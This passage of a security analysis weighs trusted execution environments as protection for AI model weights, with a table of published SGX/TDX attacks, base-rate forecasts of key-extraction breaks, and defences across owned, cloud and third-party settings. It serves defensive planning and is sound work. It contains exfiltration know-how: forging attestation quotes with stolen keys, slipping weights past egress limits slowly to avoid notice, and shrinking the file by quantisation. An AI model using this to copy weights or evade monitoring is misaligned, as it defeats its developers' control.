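This makes bulk copying through a processor leak even less practical. If loading the model takes 13 minutes and all the weights pass through the processor, a leak of 1 kilobyte per second exposes about 800 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the file. But the decryption key also passes through the processor, and it is only 32 bytes long.

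### Stealing the key

An attacker who steals a sealing key can use it to recover any copy of the key that decrypts the model weights if an enclave has stored that copy on disk. A stolen attestation key lets the attacker forge a quote and request the weight decryption key from the key server.

Once the thief has the key, the leak rate no longer matters. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data-centre connection, 1 terabyte takes

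8,000,000,000,000 bits / 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. A host may already have the encrypted file on its own disks, in which case it can decrypt the file there without sending anything.

Real attacks on keys take longer than 0.03 seconds because they need preparation and repetition, but the extra time is too short to protect the keys. ÆPIC Leak recovered an AES key in 1.35 seconds on average, and CacheOut took about a minute and a half to read a sealing key.

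Errors also matter much less in a stolen key than in stolen weights, because a thief can test guesses at a key but has no comparable test for a single wrong weight among a trillion. Borrello and colleagues note that if an attack recovers 96 bits of a 128-bit key, a desktop processor can try every value of the remaining 32 in at most 10.7 seconds.

TEE.fail showed that attackers can still take attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, and AMD's processors have had the same problem. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive their attestation keys, without physical access to the machine. AMD hashes this secret repeatedly so that old firmware receives a key that can't be used to calculate the keys of newer firmware. Anyone with the original secret can calculate all the keys and forge a report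 for any firmware version, including a fully patched one. One of Shen and Qin's two methods recovers the secret one bit at a time, which would be far too slow for copying a terabyte of weights but is enough to defeat the attestation check that decides who receives the weights' decryption key.

### What could still stop the theft

A developer can make a stolen key less useful in several ways:

- The key server can accept requests only from listed machines on a private network, which shuts out forged quotes from elsewhere.
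- The developer can encrypt parts of the model with different keys and give each machine only the keys for the part it runs. A thief who attacks one machine then gets a fraction of the weights.
- The key server can record every release and stop when it has served the expected number of machines. This can expose a forged request, but not the theft of a sealing key from a machine that already has its copy.
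- The developer can restrict access to the encrypted file, since the key is useless without it. This works against outsiders but not against a host that stores the file.

Limits on outbound data help even after a thief has both the key and the file, because they restore some of the protection that the weights' size provides. If a data centre allows only 10 megabits per second to leave the part of its network that holds the model, 1 terabyte takes more than nine days to transfer. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about three months.

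Text models can work within tight limits on outgoing data because their answers are small. A server that produces 10,000 word fragments per second, at about four bytes each, sends out 40 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a thief would need more than nine months to remove a terabyte of weights. But 500 such servers could together send out 20 megabytes per second, enough to remove the terabyte in 14 hours. The operator would have to notice within that time that customers were getting no answers, or that the traffic didn't match the requests. To avoid being noticed, a thief could use a small share of the allowance and take longer. Models that produce images or video need higher limits. A thief can also halve the size of the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, usually with a modest loss of quality.

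The limit also has to be enforced on equipment the thief doesn't control. A developer that runs its own data centre can put the limit on separate network hardware, where it still works if an intruder takes over the servers. On a rented server, the host runs the network and can lift the limit, or one of the host's employees can copy the decrypted file to a portable drive and carry it out.

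## What the record predicts for enclaves that hold model weights

The table lists the main attacks on SGX and TDX. In the access column, "operating system" also covers control of the hypervisor.

| Attack | Year | Part at fault | What it extracted | Access needed | Patched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-fault attacks | 2015 | Page tables | Text, outlines of images | Operating system | No, left to developers |
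| Cache attacks | 2017 | Caches | RSA and AES keys | Ordinary program or operating system | No, left to developers |
| SgxPectre | 2018 | Jump predictor | Sealing and attestation keys | Operating system | Microcode |
| Foreshadow | 2018 | First-level cache | Sealing and attestation keys | Ordinary program, or operating system to read any page | Microcode |
| ZombieLoad | 2019 | Line fill buffers | Data an enclave was loading | Program on the same core | Microcode, with hyperthreading off |
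| Plundervolt | 2019 | Voltage control | RSA and AES keys | Operating system | BIOS and microcode |
| Load Value Injection | 2020 | Internal buffers | AES keys, in a test | Operating system | By rebuilding enclaves |
| SGAxe | 2020 | Line fill buffers | Sealing and attestation keys | Operating system | Microcode |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | Buffer shared by all cores | ECDSA key | Operating system, as demonstrated | Microcode |
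| PLATYPUS | 2020 | Power readings | RSA and AES keys | Ordinary program or operating system | Linux update and microcode |
| VoltPillager | 2020 | Voltage regulator | RSA and AES keys | Physical | No |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Interrupt controller | Sealing and attestation keys | Operating system | Microcode and new development kit |
| PMFault | 2023 | Server management controller | RSA key | Operating system | Only on some newer boards |
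| Downfall | 2023 | Vector register buffer | Sealing key | Operating system | Microcode |
| Heckler | 2024 | Interrupts in guest Linux | Administrator access to a trust domain | Operating system | Linux update |
| TDXdown | 2024 | TDX's single-stepping defence | Instruction counts | Operating system | Yes, but TDXploit got around the fix |
| AEX-NStep | 2025 | SGX's single-stepping defence | ECDSA key, a password | Operating system | Partly, by turning hyperthreading off |
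| MDPeek | 2025 | Memory disambiguation unit | RSA keys | Operating system | No, left to developers |
| WireTap | 2025 | Memory encryption | Attestation key | Physical | No |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Memory encryption | Any enclave memory | Physical | No |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Memory encryption | Keys that certify attestation keys | Physical and operating system | No |
| TDX migration flaw | 2026 | TDX module | All memory of a trust domain | Operating system | New TDX module |
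| Gemini Lake key extraction | 2026 | Keys built into the chip | Global Wrapping Key | Physical | Older updates block the route, but nobody can change the key |
| DDRop | 2026 | Memory encryption | Forged measurements, other virtual machines' memory | Physical and operating system | No |

### A base rate for stolen keys

Attacks that expose an attestation or sealing key matter most for model weights, because a thief can use either one to get the key that decrypts the weights. From 2018 to 2025, seven attacks in the table extracted such keys: SgxPectre, Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak, Downfall, WireTap and TEE.fail. The same group built WireTap and TEE.fail on the same weakness, so it is fairer to count them as one break, which gives six breaks in eight years, or 0.75 a year.

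If breaks come at random at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.75, the probability that researchers will publish another such break on some Intel processor is 1 − e^(−0.75) = 53% within one year and 1 − e^(−2.25) = 89% within three. The probability that someone will steal a particular model is lower, because the thief also needs a vulnerable machine, the right access and enough time before the developer reacts.

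The count involves some judgement. It leaves out CacheQuote, which recovered long-term secrets of EPID, and ZombieLoad, which Kisand and Randmets cite when they warn that stolen internal keys could break all of SGX's guarantees. It also leaves out Battering RAM, which could read any keys in enclave memory. Plundervolt is a more doubtful case. It did not break attestation, but *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* considers it plausible that a well-engineered version could have. Other ways of counting change the forecast as follows:

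| What is counted | Breaks | Years | Chance in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 6 | 8 | 53% | 89% |
| Main count, starting in 2015 when SGX came out | 6 | 11 | 42% | 81% |
| Software attacks only | 5 | 8 | 46% | 85% |
| CacheQuote, ZombieLoad and Battering RAM added | 9 | 8 | 68% | 97% |
| Ice Lake Xeons only, from 2021 | 3 | 5 | 45% | 83% |

The last row matters most to someone who buys one server and keeps it. Researchers published three attacks that worked on Ice Lake Xeons, ÆPIC Leak, Downfall and WireTap, within five years of the chips going on sale.

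The formula assumes that the rate stays the same and that one break doesn't make another more likely. But a new idea often leads to several attacks in a short time. SgxPectre and Foreshadow both followed from the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, and SGAxe built on the buffer leaks of the year before. If breaks come in clusters, more years pass without any, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one in a given year. This effect is hard to see in a record of only eight years, five of which had a break.

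Requiring both an Intel and an AMD machine to approve each release of a key adds less protection when the same attack can break both. TEE.fail worked against both companies' servers because their memory encryption produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address. If each product had a 53% chance of a break in a year, both would have one in 28% of years if the breaks were independent, and more often if they shared weaknesses like this one.

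### Reasons to expect more breaks

Researchers have found flaws in the caches, the predictors, the power supply, the interrupt controller, memory encryption and the TDX module. These parts have little in common, so Intel can't expect to stop the attacks by redesigning just one of them. Most of them exist to make the machine faster or easier to manage, and each new generation adds more such parts.

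Fixes have also tended to block one route and leave a similar one open. Intel cleared the line fill buffers, but CacheOut refilled them. Intel also locked the software control for voltage, but VoltPillager and PMFault reached the voltage regulator in other ways. Moving to TDX doesn't remove the problem, since Kisand and Randmets find that most routes of attack on SGX still apply there.

AI systems now find flaws as well. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (2026) describes Mythos, an Anthropic model that discovers unknown vulnerabilities on its own. By April 2026 it had found long-standing flaws in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. It also wrote an exploit for one of these flaws, in FreeBSD, which lets an attacker take full control of a machine over the network without logging in. Calif, a security company, then used another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, to generate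 a working exploit and published it. Intel concludes that the main problem is now surviving bugs rather than finding them.

The flaws Intel discusses were memory-handling errors in software, not processor flaws. They still matter for TEEs because a trust domain contains an operating system and usually large machine-learning libraries. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that such vulnerabilities are common in widely used libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. Attestation records what a trust domain contained when it started. If an attacker later exploits a bug in PyTorch, the quote still shows the approved software, even though the attacker's code is running in the same trust domain as the decrypted weights.

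There are defences against this. Intel confirmed that the FreeBSD exploit worked on a vulnerable system and failed once Intel switched on a processor feature that keeps a protected second copy of each return address. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that protected virtual machines already have this feature, and try to catch attacks that corrupt other data to get past it. Their system checks nearly every memory write a model's software makes. On average, it made decision trees 1.07 times slower and small neural networks 2.13 times slower. It does not cover side channels or physical attacks.

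AI could also speed up the search for flaws in processors. Google's team used Gemini in the review that found five flaws in TDX, and Transynther, a much simpler tool, found Downfall by generating random code. An AI agent could plausibly read patents and manuals, guess how an undocumented buffer works and test the guess on a rented server. If that doubled the rate of breaks to 1.5 a year, the forecast chance of at least one break within a year would rise from 53% to 78%. Intel would benefit too, because it has the design documents and could find some flaws before anyone else. But its customers, who already install updates slowly, would have more of them to install.

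### Reasons to discount the record

SGX may look worse than other products partly because so many researchers have attacked it. Schwarz and Gruss explain that before SGX, few researchers studied what an attacker with full control of the operating system could learn from the processor, since such an attacker could already read an ordinary program's memory. SGX was meant to resist that attacker, which made the research worth publishing. The research was also easier because this attacker has fine control over the victim program.

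The results were also useful outside SGX. According to Schwarz and Gruss, research on how enclaves leak through branch predictors helped others discover Spectre. Foreshadow led to the discovery that one virtual machine could read another's data. Cloud companies then had to turn off hyperthreading or give both threads of a core to the same customer, which roughly halved the number of small virtual machines they could sell on a server.

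The number of published flaws depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist. SGX may therefore have a longer list of known attacks than a rival without being weaker. The rival could still be unsafe, especially against an intelligence agency that can do its own research and keep the results secret.

Most of the attacks also require physical or privileged access. Only four of the 24 in the table could work from an ordinary program: the cache attacks, Foreshadow, ZombieLoad and PLATYPUS. Six required physical access, and the other 14 required control of the operating system or hypervisor. This helps a developer that runs its own well-guarded servers, because an attacker has to break in first, but it doesn't help a customer who distrusts the host, because the host already has that access.

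Software attacks on Intel's keys may have become harder. No software attack in the table has extracted an attestation or sealing key since Downfall in August 2023. At the earlier rate of five in eight years, the chance of a three-year gap is about 15%, so this one could easily be luck. Researchers may also have turned to the memory bus because attacks there had become so cheap.

It is hard to say how often real attackers have used these methods. Researchers reported most of the attacks to Intel before publishing. Intel said it knew of no real use of Plundervolt, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the five TDX flaws against its customers. But Kisand and Randmets report that automated tools for exploiting flaws such as transient execution are already in circulation, and SGX.Fail showed that the attacks work outside the laboratory by extracting secrets from two systems in use.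 A thief who copied a model's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and an attack like Foreshadow leaves no trace in ordinary logs, so a lack of reported thefts from enclaves would be weak evidence that none had happened.

Newer designs fix some of SGX's problems. According to slides from a keynote at SysTEX, a workshop on trusted execution, protected virtual machines can use more than the 92 megabytes or so of memory available to early enclaves, but they have new side channels. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 graphics cards and 36 processors, which should make it much harder to tap the wiring inside a rack.

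Some researchers now design TEEs on the assumption that enclaves will have flaws. Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues (2026), in *KingsGuard*, call the usual assumption of flawless code and hardware unrealistic. Their experimental processor labels sensitive data and anything calculated from it, and blocks labelled data from leaving the enclave unless the program has followed an approved sequence of steps. The design made programs 5.69% slower on average. Every answer from a language model is calculated from the weights and would carry the label, so the approved route out would have to be open all the time. The design could still stop a bug from copying the weights straight into ordinary memory, but it doesn't prevent timing or physical attacks.

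### How far to rely on a TEE

The best argument for making a TEE the main barrier is that running a model requires readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet fast enough for large models. A TEE prevents an intruder with administrator rights on the server from copying the weights from memory with ordinary tools. The intruder must instead exploit a flaw in the TEE or the software inside it, which most criminals and most dishonest employees cannot do. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if a service protects both its users' prompts and its weights with the same TEE, stealing the weights means breaking the protection that customers also depend on, so the developer has a strong commercial reason to maintain it.

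Developers already use TEEs to protect prompts. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which neither the cloud provider nor Cohere is supposed to be able to read a customer's prompts or the answers. Weights are a harder case because an attacker who copies them keeps the whole model permanently, while a break-in at a prompt service exposes only the conversations that pass through it until someone fixes the vulnerability.

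Others treat a TEE as one layer among several. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) took this approach and defined five levels of security. Level 4 is meant to stop leading state-backed hacking groups, and Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommended TEEs for both levels once suitable ones were available. The TEE had to resist physical attacks, create the weights' encryption key internally and keep it there, and run only signed code that auditors had checked for leaks.

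SGX and TDX servers don't meet the condition about physical attacks, because Intel treats those attacks as out of scope. That was already true in 2024, but it mattered less when tapping the memory bus seemed to need a well-equipped laboratory. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their design and listed theft of attestation keys as a risk. Four months later, TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel servers. The design was still sensible, because the two companies also told developers to add other defences and audit the whole system. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes confidential computing as something to use "as part of a security system" for weights.

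The strongest case against relying on TEEs to stop a state comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which also calls for better TEEs. It drafts requirements for RAND's highest security level and was written with help from security staff at several AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can afford as many $1,000 interposers as it needs and can pay someone to install them. The draft also notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell cards depend on the processor's TEE to isolate their memory and check their code, so a break in TDX could also expose weights on the card.

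Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an attacker could leak the weights by combining approved operations that are harmless separately. They want accelerators that protect their own memory whatever the host does, and that resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, already doesn't require users to trust the main processor. Commercial chips with such features would take years to develop. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has since proposed a national sprint to reach SL5.

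These views concern different attackers, so they conflict less than they seem to. A TEE is a strong barrier against an ordinary intruder, but a state can probably get past one if it is the only defense. The extent of the other defenses depends mainly on who holds the machine.

### The developer's own data centre

A developer that owns its servers can guard the building, install updates immediately and release keys only to machines on its own list. The TEE mainly protects against a hacker who has taken over the operating system, or an employee with administrator rights. For models at the top two levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer should have no readable copy. It could train the model inside a TEE, or destroy the unencrypted weights after making an encrypted copy.

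The SL5 draft assumes that some defences will fail. It puts the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated section of the network in a single building, not a processor enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave this section, even if an intruder has broken everything else. To stay within the limit, the developer can remove a model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out. Nobody may enter the protected area alone, so a person installing DDRop's interposer, which takes only minutes, would need a colleague who didn't notice or was also involved.

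In this setting, a new break in the TEE is dangerous only if an intruder is in a position to use it. If the developer puts the chance of such an intruder at 5% over three years, a figure chosen only for illustration, the forecast of 89% becomes 0.89 × 0.05, or about 4%. The thief still has to get the weights past the limit on outgoing data. This setup is inconvenient because someone has to carry encrypted drives to move a large model to another site. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

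### A rented cloud

A cloud company controls the operating system and can open the servers, so it can use all 24 attacks. Another customer has enough access for only the four that an ordinary program could carry out. A TEE still protects the weights from other customers and from most of the host's staff. To carry out a physical attack, an employee would have to get into the right building and risk discovery.

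The developer can easily weaken this protection through its choice of key server. The most convenient choice is usually the cloud company's own key service, which the developer can set to release a key only to an attested TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a hacker who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, change the key service's rules to allow an ordinary login, and decrypt the weights. This attack doesn't require a flaw in the processor. The cloud company could also bypass the rules, since it runs the key service.

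A key server on the developer's own premises avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. The developer can also connect the server only when a machine needs to load the model, so a thief with a forged quote usually can't reach it. RAND's top two levels effectively require the key server to run inside the TEE, which is difficult on some cloud systems because their enclaves have no permanent storage.

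When the developer fixes a bug in its enclave, the key server must stop accepting the old version. Otherwise an attacker can run the old version on a genuine, fully patched machine, pass attestation and use the bug to reach the weights.

Some of the protection in a cloud also comes from the provider's own design and audits. Amazon says its Nitro system gives its operators no access to customers' data, and it had the security firm NCC Group review this claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that such claims are hard for outsiders to verify.

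Over a three-year contract, the developer should expect at least one new attack that exposes keys. It needs a plan for responding, including who can stop the key server and whether it can serve customers elsewhere while the host installs updates. A cloud is a reasonable place for models that criminals or competitors would like to steal, but a rented server has too few defences besides the enclave to protect a model that a state would spend heavily to get.

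### A machine held by an outside party

Sometimes a customer, a government or an outside evaluator wants to run a model on its own hardware. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator in this arrangement runs the host, the firmware and the network, but must never see unencrypted weights, the model's keys or the contents of memory while the model runs.

Once the developer has released the decryption key to such a machine, the TEE is the only technical barrier left. The operator can attach an interposer openly and can ruin a few servers while practising. If the machine keeps a sealed copy of the key, the operator can also take the machine offline, stop installing updates and try each new attack as researchers publish it. Someone who did this with an Ice Lake server in 2021 would have had three attacks to try by the end of 2025.

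The 89% forecast therefore applies here with almost no reduction, provided the operator wants the weights and the model is still valuable in three years. Keeping the key only in memory, so that the machine must fetch it again after each restart, would reduce this risk but wouldn't stop an operator who already has a working attack.

A TEE can still be worthwhile for older or smaller models, or when the operator has signed a contract and has a reputation to lose. It prevents casual copying and makes it hard to pass off a theft as an accident. For a frontier model, it is safer to keep the weights with the developer and have evaluators work in the developer's building or send their tests to the model there. The evaluators then have to trust the developer to run the model they asked for. Attestation can help with that, although DDRop has shown that a server's owner can forge it.
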